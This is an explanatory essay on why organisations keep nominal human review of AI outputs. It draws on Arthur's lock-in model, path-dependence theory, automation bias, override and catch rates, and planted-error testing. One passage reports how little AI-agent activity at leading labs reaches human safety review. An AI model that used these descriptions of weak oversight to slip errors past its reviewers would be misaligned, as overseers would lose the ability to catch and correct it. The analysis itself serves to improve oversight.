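# Increasing Returns, Sunk Investment and the Persistence of Ineffective Human Review of AI

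## Human review of AI outputs and what makes it nominal

Human review of AI outputs is a step in which a person checks what an AI system has produced and can change or stop it, before or after it takes effect. Insurers, welfare agencies, employers, hospitals and police forces all use it, mostly as a safeguard against the system's mistakes. A recurring complaint is that reviewers check less carefully over time but go on approving outputs, and the organisation goes on recording their approvals, while wrong outputs pass through much as they would without a reviewer. Economics, psychology and law offer different explanations of why organisations keep such a procedure.

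A claims assessor at a health insurer, for example, may have to decide whether to pay for a treatment that a doctor has ordered. Software compares the request with the coverage rules, gathers the relevant parts of the patient's file, writes a summary and recommends an answer. The assessor opens the next item in the queue, reads the summary and clicks an answer. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large American insurers in which 44% used AI to adjudicate claims. Many plans must have a medical professional review every denial, and the paper raises the concern that the summary gives this reviewer a preconceived answer. It adds that hard evidence on how well the tools work remains scarce.

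An older case is better documented. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described a system called PXDX at the insurer Cigna. Software flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match a list of accepted procedures, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The case is evidence of how cursory human review can become, but it is only an analogy for modern AI because PXDX applied a fixed list of rules.

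Public benefits offices face the same question. In *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reports that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said AI would not replace human claims processors, and that a member of Congress said some employees had found the tools producing incorrect information. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reports a similar complaint from employees about an automated claims tool. Keeping human processors does not by itself show how many of these errors they catch.

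### When the person looks

The claims assessor gives approval before action, which means nothing happens until a person consents. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that review at this point is the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. The drawback is that a person must make a decision on every output.

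When volume makes it impractical to review every output beforehand, an organisation can let the system act and have people check a sample afterwards. The EDPS warns that harm may already have happened by then, that people whose cases are not sampled get no check, and that a fault affecting only a small group may never appear in the sample. However, a reviewer with forty files to examine has time to read them. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) explicitly hypothesises that at high volume a sampled audit catches more errors than approval of every action.

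Human reviewers can see a very small share of AI outputs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that less than 0.01% of the activity of AI agents working inside the leading AI companies reaches dedicated human safety review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. Other software picks those 50, so they are not a random sample, and an error that the monitors miss is unlikely to reach a person.

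Review on appeal starts only when somebody objects. Patients contest a small fraction of insurers' denials, yet Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the American public programme for older people) in which nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. One who did was a physician with a $350 bill for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor rejected the appeal, and the physician won only when an outside reviewer examined the file, seven months after the test. Hardly anyone appeals a mistake in their own favour, so appeals also leave most of those errors uncorrected.

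### What a reviewer needs

A person can occupy any of these positions and make no difference. The EDPS adopts four necessary conditions from earlier academic work: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) breaks the task down further. A sign of error must be available to the reviewer, who must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the skill and permission to act on it. A reviewer therefore needs competence, time, information, authority and motivation.

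Each of these is necessary, so plenty of one does not make up for the lack of another. Cigna's reviewers had competence and authority, since they were doctors with the power to decide claims. But according to former employees, they saw no patient records, and 1.2 seconds would have left no time to read any. In Poland's employment offices, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS recounts that they had heavy caseloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, staff could in theory stop a wrong debt notice, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

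Even a well-placed reviewer tends to check less carefully over time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experiments have found it even among experienced radiologists. When a system is right 98 times in 100, reviewers who agree with it are usually right, which encourages them to keep agreeing. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. They argue on conceptual grounds that severe failures are too rare to close the gap.

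A higher volume of outputs makes this worse because reviewers have less time for each one. Loss of skill also makes it worse. A reviewer who only approves outputs stops doing the underlying task, and Ghanem, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, argues that this removes the practice that keeps human intervention competent. It seems reasonable to infer that deference and loss of skill reinforce each other, because reviewers who are less sure of their own judgement have more reason to defer, and deferring gives them even less practice.

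The drift can affect only part of a queue, so one reviewer may do real review on some cases and simply confirm the machine's output on others. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who uses software that scores each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but in practice concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a person clicked the button.

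### Measuring nominal review

Nominal review is human review that an organisation carries out and records but that changes few or no wrong outputs. Because the definition depends on results, a training certificate or a complete set of signatures cannot show whether a review is nominal. Two rates help to assess this, though people often confuse them. The override rate is the share of all AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that they detect.

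An organisation can easily count overrides, and the ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, tells organisations to log them with reasons. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, is harder to measure because a log of clicks doesn't record how many outputs were wrong. In an invented example, reviewers in two offices each see 10,000 outputs and override 50. Their catch rates could still be very different, because one office may have received many more wrong outputs than the other.

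| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 50 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs among the overrides | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate | 10% | 100% |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 180 | 0 |

The two offices look identical on a management dashboard that shows only overrides. Office B has excellent reviewers and a very good system, while Office A's reviewers let nine in ten errors through. Thirty of Office A's overrides also changed outputs that were correct. If each of those replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the office ends up with 210 wrong decisions, ten more than with no review.

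The override rate becomes informative once someone has measured the system's error rate independently. Each correction requires an override, so the share of errors that reviewers correct cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. For Office A, that ceiling is 0.5% divided by 2%, or 25%. Ghanem recommends this comparison as an indicator and says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing.

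According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, so they overrode it in at most 5%. They could be catching every error if the system errs in 4% of cases, but at most a quarter of the errors if it errs in 20%. More generally, Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a long run of unchanged approvals is as consistent with a strong model as with ceremonial review.

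The calculation in the table also assumes that reviewers override every error they detect. If managers forbid overrides, the review can be nominal even when reviewers notice a large share of the errors.

The 82% success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage does not show the error rate among all denials, because it covers only the denials that people appealed. Those people presumably had better cases than those who gave up.

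The more direct method is to plant errors. A tester prepares outputs that are known to be wrong, mixes them unmarked into the ordinary queue, counts how many the reviewers stop, and withdraws the rest before they take effect. If reviewers stop 10 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 10%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6% to 17%. American airport security uses software that adds fictitious weapons to the X-ray images screeners are watching. Clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. Pistillo and colleagues cite both as precedents for testing the people who review AI agents, and report that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers at the leading AI companies. The ICO suggests a similar test using deliberately misleading information, which it calls "mystery shopping".

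Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers perform. People behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues note, and the airport images are partly meant to keep screeners alert, so testing itself changes how they perform. A tester's invented mistakes may also be easier to spot than the system's own, which tend to look plausible, particularly to a reviewer who has just read the system's reasoning. Ghanem proposes measuring this difference by dividing the share of the machine's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors the reviewer misses. A reviewer who misses 90% of the machine's own errors and 60% of the planted ones scores 1.5, and any score above 1 means that the planted test overstates the real catch rate. Computing the ratio first requires experts to identify a set of the machine's own errors, which takes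 careful work. Because of this likely overstatement, a low catch rate on planted errors is stronger evidence than a high one, provided the planted errors are no harder to spot than real ones.

### Why keep it?

Suppose Office A runs the test and learns that its reviewers catch one error in ten. It is paying salaries and accepting delay for very little protection. It could check a careful sample instead, give reviewers fewer cases and more time, or drop the review and spend the money on a better system. Yet organisations in this position often keep the review unchanged.

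A sunk cost is money or effort that has already been spent and cannot be recovered, such as last year's bill for training the reviewers. A switching cost is what the organisation must still spend or lose to change methods, such as the expense of rebuilding the queue software and retraining the staff. Under the textbook account of rational choice, an organisation deciding whether to change methods should ignore sunk costs and count switching costs in full.

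There are at least four possible explanations for why organizations keep a human review that no longer works. The lock-in view is based on the economist W. Brian Arthur's theory of competing technologies, in which each use makes the existing procedure more beneficial to use again, until a better method can no longer displace it. On the sunk-cost view, managers continue the review to justify what they have already invested in it. On the efficiency view, they keep it because they correctly judge that the drawbacks of changing it would outweigh the benefits. On the legitimacy view, the review survives because it satisfies the law, reassures outsiders and establishes in advance who will be blamed, whether or not it catches errors.

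## Arthur's model of increasing returns and lock-in

Arthur's model shows how one technology can take over a market when another would have served as well or better. The model assumes increasing returns, which means that the more people have adopted a method, the more the next person gains by adopting it. Economists had mostly studied diminishing returns. *Increasing Returns*, a summary on Arthur's website, illustrates diminishing returns with hydroelectric power in Norway. The country has a limited number of good sites, so hydroelectricity becomes more expensive as the best ones are used, and it ends up sharing the market with oil.

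To illustrate increasing returns, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive at about the same time and people may drive on either side of the road. Nobody has a preference, and at first drivers use both sides. Once one side gets well ahead, every other driver has a strong reason to join it, and everyone ends up on the same side. An event as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning might have decided which side that was, and no study of the drivers' preferences could have revealed it in advance.

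Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published a version of it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur uses "technology" to mean any way of carrying out an economic purpose, including a pure method with no machinery. The definition is broad enough to cover a procedure for reviewing AI outputs, but Arthur was writing about things like engines and keyboards, and applying his model to human review is an analogy.

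### Two technologies, two types of adopter

A large number of people own an obsolete machine. Each of them keeps it until it breaks down, then must immediately choose technology A or technology B and stay with it. Half of them are of type R and naturally prefer A. The other half are of type S and naturally prefer B. What each person gets from a technology also depends on how many people have chosen it already:

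| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type adopter | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type adopter | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. aR is what A would be worth to an R-type adopter if nobody else had chosen it, and r is the amount each earlier adopter adds to that value. The other terms are defined in the same way. R-types prefer A, so aR is larger than bR, and S-types prefer B, so bS is larger than aS. Returns are increasing when r and s are positive, diminishing when they are negative, and constant when they are zero.

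An outside observer knows all these values but doesn't know when each machine will break down, so to the observer, the next person to choose is equally likely to be an R or an S. Arthur calls the unknown details that determine the order in which people choose "historical small events".

### How a lead becomes permanent

A's lead, d = nA − nB, starts at zero. As long as people follow their natural preferences, each R raises it by one and each S lowers it by one, so it follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses.

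With increasing returns, a large enough lead changes people's choices. An S-type adopter will choose A despite preferring B when

aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB

Moving the terms around gives s(nA − nB) > bS − aS, and dividing by s gives the threshold:

d > (bS − aS)/s

The same steps for an R-type adopter show when B is far enough ahead to win over people who prefer A:

d < −(aR − bR)/r

Suppose that R-types value A at 3.5 more than B, S-types value B at 1.5 more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 1. S-types then switch to A once it leads by 2, the first whole number above 1.5, and R-types switch to B once it leads by 4. When A leads by 2, the next person chooses A whatever their type. That raises the lead to 3 and gives the following person even more reason to choose A, so the lead never shrinks again. The thresholds are called absorbing barriers because a walk that reaches one stays beyond it.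 The walk must eventually reach one, because five R-types in a row are always enough to lock in A if neither technology is locked in already, and such a run is bound to occur.

The order in which people arrive can determine which technology they all adopt. Suppose there are two R-types and four S-types. If the R-types arrive first, both choose A, its lead reaches 2, and all four S-types then choose A as well. If the S-types arrive first, all four choose B, and both R-types then choose B too.

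Arthur uses "lock-in" for any case in which one technology takes over the market, even if it is the better one. In the debate over human review, the word refers only to cases in which people keep choosing a worse method because its accumulated advantages outweigh the difference in quality.

Diminishing returns turn the same thresholds into reflecting barriers. If each earlier adopter subtracts 1 instead of adding 1, an R-type still prefers A at the start but switches to B when A is 4 ahead, because A has become crowded. Both types then choose B, and the lead falls back to 3. When B is 2 ahead, both types choose A. A's lead therefore stays between −2 and 4. A's market share after n choices is 0.5 + d/2n, so after 1,000 choices it can't be more than 50.2%, and the two technologies split the market almost evenly.

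Under constant returns, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B, so the lead follows a random walk with no barriers. Its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of choices. After 10,000 choices, a typical lead is about 100, which again leaves both shares close to one half.

### The odds and the length of the contest

Under increasing returns A's chance of winning follows from a simple argument. Until somebody switches, every choice is as likely to raise the lead by one as to lower it by one. Over many repetitions of the contest, the average final lead must therefore be zero. If A wins with probability p, the contest ends at +2 with probability p and at −4 with probability 1 − p, so

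2p − 4(1 − p) = 0

and p is 4/6. Putting the two general thresholds in place of 2 and 4 gives

A's chance = s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)]

In the example, the formula gives 3.5/5, or 0.7, which is slightly more than 4/6. The difference arises because the formula places the barriers at 1.5 and −3.5, while a real lead moves in whole steps and must reach 2 or −4.

In the formula, A's chances improve when its natural supporters feel strongly about it, because they hold out longer against B. Somewhat oddly, A's chances also improve when the S-types care a great deal about what others have chosen, because that makes them easier to win over. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, which restates the 1989 article, swaps the two technologies' chances in its formula for equal numbers of R and S, though its formula for unequal numbers assigns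 them correctly.

A similar argument gives the average length of the contest. Each coin-toss step raises the average square of the lead by 1, because the average of (d + 1)² and (d − 1)² is d² + 1. The average number of choices therefore equals the average square of the final lead, which in the example is 4/6 × 4 + 2/6 × 16 = 8. In general, the average number of choices is the product of the distances to the two barriers, here 2 × 4.

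Weak returns can therefore take a very long time to produce lock-in. In an encyclopedia article on path dependence, Douglas Puffert adapts a numerical example from Arthur's 1989 article. Each type of adopter values its favourite technology at 2 more than the other, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value. Lock-in then requires a lead of more than 20, which takes 441 choices on average. In *Competing Technologies*, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010) ran simulations with 10,000 adopters, a preference gap of 0.6 and a gain of 0.01 from each earlier adopter. Lock-in required a lead of just over 60, which by the same arithmetic should take about 3,700 choices on average. All ten runs headed for lock-in, though not always before the 10,000th adopter. When they halved the gain to 0.005, the contest often remained open at the end, as expected, since the average rises to more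 than 14,000 choices. An organisation might well replace a method, or close down, before returns this weak produced lock-in.

### Four properties

Arthur compares the three kinds of returns on four properties:

| | Predictable | Flexible | Ergodic | Necessarily efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing returns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing returns | No | No | No | No |

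An outcome is predictable if an observer can make forecasts of market share that get closer and closer to the true share as adoption grows. Under diminishing returns, a forecast of one half meets this condition. Under increasing returns, the observer can calculate that one technology will take the market and that A's chance is 4 in 6. But a forecast that A will have two-thirds of the market would be wrong every time, because A's share ends up close to either zero or one.

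A process is ergodic if different sequences of small events lead to the same market shares in the long run. The earlier example of six adopters shows how increasing returns make a process non-ergodic. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls economic changes "path-dependent" when remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page's introduction to Arthur's article, distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. Arthur's model illustrates this distinction, since every run starts with no adopters on either side and the runs diverge only because of what happens afterwards.

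Flexibility concerns policy. An outcome is flexible if an arbitrarily small change in what a technology is worth, made at any stage, can still affect how many people choose it later. When A first reaches a lead of 2 in the example, S-types prefer it by only 0.5, so a subsidy of 0.6 for B would win them back. Ten adoptions later they prefer A by 10.5, and the same subsidy has no effect. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should intervene at the outset. (Constant returns are inflexible for a duller reason, which is that everybody has a fixed preference and a tiny subsidy changes nobody's mind.)

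Even a large improvement in a rival technology may come too late to break lock-in. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar waited until A had taken two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters, then multiplied B's natural appeal by ten and divided A's by ten, and lock-in survived every time. It broke only when they changed the values by roughly another factor of ten, so whether lock-in holds in this model always depends on the size of the rival's advantage. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) argue in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* that escape requires an influence besides the market and the technology, such as political decision-making.

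The remaining property is the most controversial. The basic model cannot show much waste, because R-types and S-types disagree about which technology is better. Arthur therefore also considered a market in which everyone agrees. In the version that Puffert reproduces, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B is worth only 4 to its first adopter but gains 3 with every ten. The first person chooses A, which makes A slightly better but not B, so everyone after them also chooses A.

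If they had all chosen B, it would have matched A after 30 adoptions, the point at which either technology is worth 13. After 90 adoptions, B would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A. A hundred adopters would have received 1,885 in total from B, instead of the 1,495 they receive from A. But the first adopter would have given up 6 by choosing B, and the gains would have gone to later adopters.

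This result fails Arthur's later test of efficiency. As *Dynamic Modeling of Competing Technology Designs, Pricing and Consumer Dynamics* (Fellman, Groothuis and colleagues, 2007) restates it, an outcome is path-efficient if the less-adopted technology would never have given higher returns had people developed it equally. Each person in the example chose the better option available at the time. Arthur claims only that such choices can add up to a poor result, and they can also add up to a good one.

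### What the model assumes

Arthur deliberately kept the model simple, and some of the simplifications matter more than others. He notes that the main results hold with more than two technologies and with unequal numbers of R and S adopters. They also appear to hold when every adopter is different, provided that their preferences are suitably related. In that case, more and more people switch as one technology's lead grows, instead of a whole type switching at a single point.

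If returns stop growing, lock-in may not occur. Suppose that in the earlier example each technology stops gaining after its tenth adopter. If both reach ten before either gets far enough ahead, each carries the same bonus of 10, the bonuses cancel out, and R-types and S-types keep choosing their favourites indefinitely. Arthur himself notes that when the gains from experience run out, the technologies can share the market, much as they do under constant returns. But the levelling off must come early enough. If A pulls ahead when B has only one adopter, B never catches up. In human review, some gains seem likely to level off, since the twentieth department to use a training course probably adds less to it than the second did.

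The model also assumes that people notice and act on any difference in payoff, however slight. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar changed this so that adopters ignored a lead smaller than 5% of the market and followed their own preference instead. Lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten, because the lead needed to cause it now grows with the market. After 10,000 choices that lead is 500, while chance alone typically produces a lead of about 100. The results were similar when people would abandon their natural preference only for a gain of at least 5%.

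Positive feedback alone does not guarantee lock-in either. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes a standard example, the Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red and one blue ball, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats. Every red draw makes the next red draw more likely. Yet the share of red balls settles at a value that could lie anywhere between zero and one, and both colours keep a share. A monopoly emerges under stronger feedback, when a technology's chance of being adopted next rises more than proportionally with its market share.

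The model also assumes that nobody can wait and that a person's payoff depends only on earlier choices, so there is no reason to guess what others will do next. With a real standard, such as a keyboard layout, the payoff also depends on later adopters. Arthur expected this to make lock-in worse in most cases, because a belief that one standard will prevail can be enough to make it prevail.

Nobody in the model owns or promotes a technology. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, regard this as a serious weakness. As Puffert recounts their argument, the owner of B in the hundred-adopter example could sell it below cost at first, attract enough users to make it the better product, and recover the money later. Puffert replies that this requires the owner and the buyers to foresee how the payoffs will develop, which they often can't do with a new product. Liebowitz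 and Margolis's objection is also weaker when a method has no owner who would profit from its spread, which is probably true of many internal procedures.

### When the conditions change

Arthur remarks that the most common real case fits none of these models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time conditions change, users and the surrounding equipment have adapted to it, and better alternatives cannot get started. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN, the American colour television system and the QWERTY keyboard, although other economists dispute that QWERTY is inferior.

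In a footnote to the 1983 paper, Arthur fits this case into the model by having a limited number of R-types arrive first and only S-types after them. With the values used earlier, suppose ten R-types adopt A, which is the better choice for them. The world then changes, and the next person is an S-type, who would get 1.5 more from B if both had the same number of users. But A has ten users and B has none, so A is worth 8.5 more to this person. The S-type chooses A, as does everyone who follows.

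This version needs no accident. An observer who knew that the change was coming could predict the outcome, and the original decision was correct. The outcome is still inefficient and difficult to reverse. A locked-in practice's rationality shift is the point at which changed circumstances turn it from useful to harmful. This version seems a better analogy for human review than the contest between R and S, because an organisation may well have introduced review when reviewers had fewer outputs to check and caught more of the errors.

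Railway gauges show how long such a practice can last. According to Puffert, the British engineer George Stephenson took his gauge, the distance between the rails, from the primitive coal tramways he had worked on near Newcastle, where horses had once pulled the carts. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's, including lines on which trains run at 300 kilometres per hour.

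The gauge lasted because railways replace track and wheels at different times, and each new part has to fit the old ones. Neighbouring railways also gain by using the same gauge. Durability cannot explain why the gauge lasted, because none of the original track or rolling stock survives. Puffert regards durability as the least interesting source of persistence. A firm may keep an old machine because it has already paid for it and running it costs less than buying another, but only until the machine wears out.

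### Twenty departments

The following example uses invented numbers to apply the changed-conditions case to human review. It changes Arthur's model in two ways. Departments can switch methods at any time, whereas Arthur's adopters choose once. The value of a method depends on how many departments use it now, whereas in Arthur's model it depends on how many adopters have ever chosen it.

An organisation has twenty departments, and in all of them a person approves each AI output before it takes effect. When the departments adopted this review, it was worth 11 to each of them on its own merits because reviewers caught many errors. Each department that used it added 0.5 to its value for every user, for instance because departments could share trainers and records. An alternative, such as carefully checking a sample of outputs, was worth 9 on its own merits and would have gained 0.5 per user in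 the same way, so the departments chose well.

Then the volume of outputs grew, reviewers began to approve almost everything, and the value of the review on its own merits fell from 11 to 2, while the alternative was still worth 9.

| | Legacy review | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Value on its own merits | 2 | 9 |
| Added by each current user | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value today, with 20 users and 0 users | 12 | 9 |
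| Value if all twenty departments used it | 12 | 19 |

A department considering a move sees twenty users of the current option and none of the alternative. It gets 12 by staying and 9 by moving first, so it stays. (Counting itself as the alternative's first user would raise the 9 to 9.5, which wouldn't change the decision.) The other nineteen departments reach the same answer. Together the twenty receive 240, but they would receive 380 if they all moved.

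Arthur's threshold gives the same result. The alternative is better by 7 on its own merits, and each user adds 0.5 to an option's value. The legacy review therefore stays in place as long as it leads by more than 7/0.5, or 14 users, and it leads by 20.

The rationality shift came when the value of the review on its own merits dropped below 9. From then on, every department would have been better off if all of them had moved, but none would have gained by moving alone. Even if the review caught no errors and its value on its own merits fell to zero, staying would be worth 10, more than the 9 available to the first department to leave.

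No department in this example is trying to justify past spending, and a department that moves loses only the shared benefits. Each correctly judges that it would be worse off moving alone. Unlike Arthur's adopters, however, the departments have a common management that might move them together, and they can switch, so the legacy review's lead can shrink as well as grow.

The result also depends heavily on the 0.5 that each user adds. If each user added less than 0.35, twenty users would be worth less than 7, and the first department to leave would gain. Any claim that a real organisation is in this position therefore needs evidence that its departments benefit from using the same review, and by enough to outweigh what a better method would give them.

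## The lock-in view: how a review procedure entrenches itself in an organisation

If the legacy review catches too few errors, management could order all twenty departments to switch procedures on the same day, so that none would have to go first. An account of lock-in inside an organisation has to explain why management might never give that order, or why it might not work.

The most developed account is *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009), by Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, three management scholars in Germany. They objected that researchers mostly used "path dependence" as a metaphor for any influence of the past. Every decision has a history, so they reserved the term for practices that positive feedback makes harder and harder to leave.

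Arthur's model needs several changes before it fits an organisation. His adopters respond only to payoffs, whereas people at work may also repeat a practice because change makes them anxious, because they mainly notice evidence that supports it, or because it protects their position. Chance determines the order of events in his model, but organisations often choose a path deliberately. The video standard VHS, for example, owed much of its victory over Betamax to an agreement between its backer Matsushita and the major Hollywood studios. Organisations usually introduce human review deliberately, so the theory can apply to it even without a chance event at the start.

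The most serious difference is that managers can tell employees what to do. Sydow and colleagues accept that an order can in principle stop an inefficient practice. They doubt that an order alone is usually enough, because managers can't see or control much of what happens informally, and their interventions have unintended effects.

*Can hierarchy hold back the dynamics of self-reinforcing processes?* (Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau, 2019) examines this kind of entrenchment in a computer simulation. A thousand simulated employees repeatedly choose between two incompatible rules, such as handling cases in order of arrival or in order of urgency. Each employee multiplies a random expectation of each rule's success by a factor that grows as the rule spreads, because a widespread rule fits better with the organisation's other rules. Without this factor, the employees split about evenly.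 With the factor at full strength, one rule came to dominate. A few employees still deviate. By the model's formula, when 97% follow a rule, the factor favours it about 17 to 1, and roughly 3% choose the other rule in any round.

The researchers then gave each employee a superior, who promotes whichever rule the superior currently follows. Authority had the stronger effect at first, but in most situations the self-reinforcing process eventually outweighed it. Each run starts with the two rules equally common, so the simulation supports the claim that lock-in can develop under a hierarchy. It is weaker evidence about whether a determined director could end an existing lock-in.

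### From an open choice to lock-in

Sydow and colleagues divide the process into three phases: preformation, formation and lock-in. Suppose a benefits office buys software that recommends whether to grant each claim, and the office has to decide how people will check the recommendations.

During preformation the office could have a caseworker approve every recommendation, have a small team audit a sample, or wait for appeals. The choice isn't completely free, since an office where supervisors have always signed decisions will probably want a signature here too. The office chooses to have a caseworker approve every recommendation. It could still switch easily at this stage, and nobody can tell whether the choice will matter in ten years.

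Formation begins if the choice sets off positive feedback, so that each use of the procedure makes the next more attractive and the alternatives lose support. The office trains caseworkers to approve recommendations, orders software with an approval screen and writes the task into job descriptions. It can still switch to another procedure, but switching becomes harder every year.

In the lock-in phase the practice continues, and new staff have to adopt it, even when a better one is available. The obstacle may be how people think, what they consider proper, or resources such as money and software. In a later article with the same main title, *Organizational Path Dependence*, Schreyögg and Sydow (2011) expect most real lock-ins to combine these. A new manager at the benefits office might be unable to imagine a claim without a signature, feel that dropping the signature would be wrong, and have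 no budget for different software.

Arthur's properties therefore belong to different phases. The outcome is unpredictable only at the beginning, and the process is inflexible only towards the end.

A locked-in practice may work well for years. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, distinguish lock-in, the loss of the ability to change, from the rationality shift that makes the practice harmful. They cite Polaroid and Kodak, whose skills in film photography were an advantage until digital cameras arrived. By then, neither firm could adapt.

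For human review, the shift could come from a rise in volume, as it did in the twenty departments, or from an improvement in the software. If reviewers relax by more than the software improves, more errors may get through. This is an inference from the research on automation bias.

Whether a practice has become inefficient also depends on whom it affects and what it is compared with. Sydow and colleagues insist that anyone who calls a lock-in inefficient must say for whom, since the answer can differ between a department, the whole organisation and its industry. A two-second approval may suit a department with a backlog but harm the people whose claims it decides. The natural comparison for human review is another method that would catch more errors for the same money.

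The theory of organisational path dependence requires an earlier period of success. According to Sydow and colleagues, this separates path dependence from escalation of commitment, in which a course of action fails from the start and managers persist to justify themselves. By that criterion, a review that never caught many errors is not path dependent, however long it lasts.

### Room to vary inside the corridor

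Organisational lock-in is rarely total. Sydow and colleagues compare it to a corridor because a core pattern stays fixed while people interpret it and carry it out in different ways. The pattern lasts only as long as people keep repeating it.

In nominal review, the core pattern might be that a named person approves every output before it takes effect. One caseworker may read the whole file and phone the claimant, while another reads the first line of a summary and clicks to approve. Both have followed the procedure and leave the same entry in the log. The forces that hold the procedure in place therefore do not stop the checking from deteriorating.

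The corridor also leaves room for reform that doesn't change the core. Sydow and colleagues report that semiconductor firms spent a decade searching for a new way to print circuits on chips while continuing to extend the existing one. An organisation worried about its reviewers might similarly add a second signature, a refresher course and a clearer screen. Some of these changes may help, but the organisation can make all of them without asking whether a person should be approving every output.

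### Four mechanisms

A practice is path-dependent only if at least one self-reinforcing mechanism has entrenched it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) lists Arthur's four sources of increasing returns: large set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. Sydow and colleagues keep the last three and add complementarity. They don't discuss AI, so the applications to human review below are inferences.

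Coordination effects arise when a rule becomes more useful to each person as more people follow it, because everyone can predict what the others will do. Fixed working hours are an example. In an organisation that reviews AI outputs, the payments team may release money when it sees an approval, the complaints team may look up who gave it, and the auditors may draw their samples from the list of approvals. None of them needs to know how the decision was made. If a department switched to checking only a sample of outputs, it would send out files without an approval, and every other team would have to work out what to do with them.

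Most of this benefit doesn't depend on the reviewer catching errors. The payments team needs to know that a file is finished, and a careless approval conveys that as well as a careful one. The benefit can therefore survive, and even grow, after the catch rate has collapsed. This is probably the most important step in the argument for lock-in, because it explains how a procedure can keep benefiting its users after it stops doing what they introduced it to do.

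Complementarity means that two practices are worth more together than apart. If K is the value of a practice or combination of practices, then

K(x + y) > K(x) + K(y)

Henry Ford's system of mass production combined assembly lines, strict supervision, and low-skilled workers who were easy to hire and fire, and each part made the others more useful. Petermann and colleagues describe how such a combination entrenches itself. When a new problem comes up, people prefer a solution that fits their existing rules, because one that doesn't fit brings extra costs. The solution they adopt then becomes another rule that the next one has to fit.

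An organisation could build many other arrangements around an approval step. Suppose the audit log has a field for the reviewer's name, and a pay grade depends on how many approvals a team handles. Under the contract with the software supplier, a case is complete when a person approves it, and the software won't release a letter until someone clicks. Each of these was a sensible addition at the time, but replacing the approval step now means changing all four.

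The closest documented parallel is a case study by Blagoev and Schreyögg (2019), described by Sydow and colleagues, of an organisation with extremely long working days. Over time the organisation adapted its recruitment, project prices, internal meetings and calculation tables to the long hours. Each adaptation strengthened the existing practice, and shortening the days would have meant changing the prices too.

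Sydow and colleagues argue, however, that if resources fit together without the fit getting tighter, switching may be difficult but doesn't get harder over time. An organisation that bought its log, contract and software as one package on the first day has a switching cost, but it has a self-reinforcing process only if it kept adding things that depended on the approval step.

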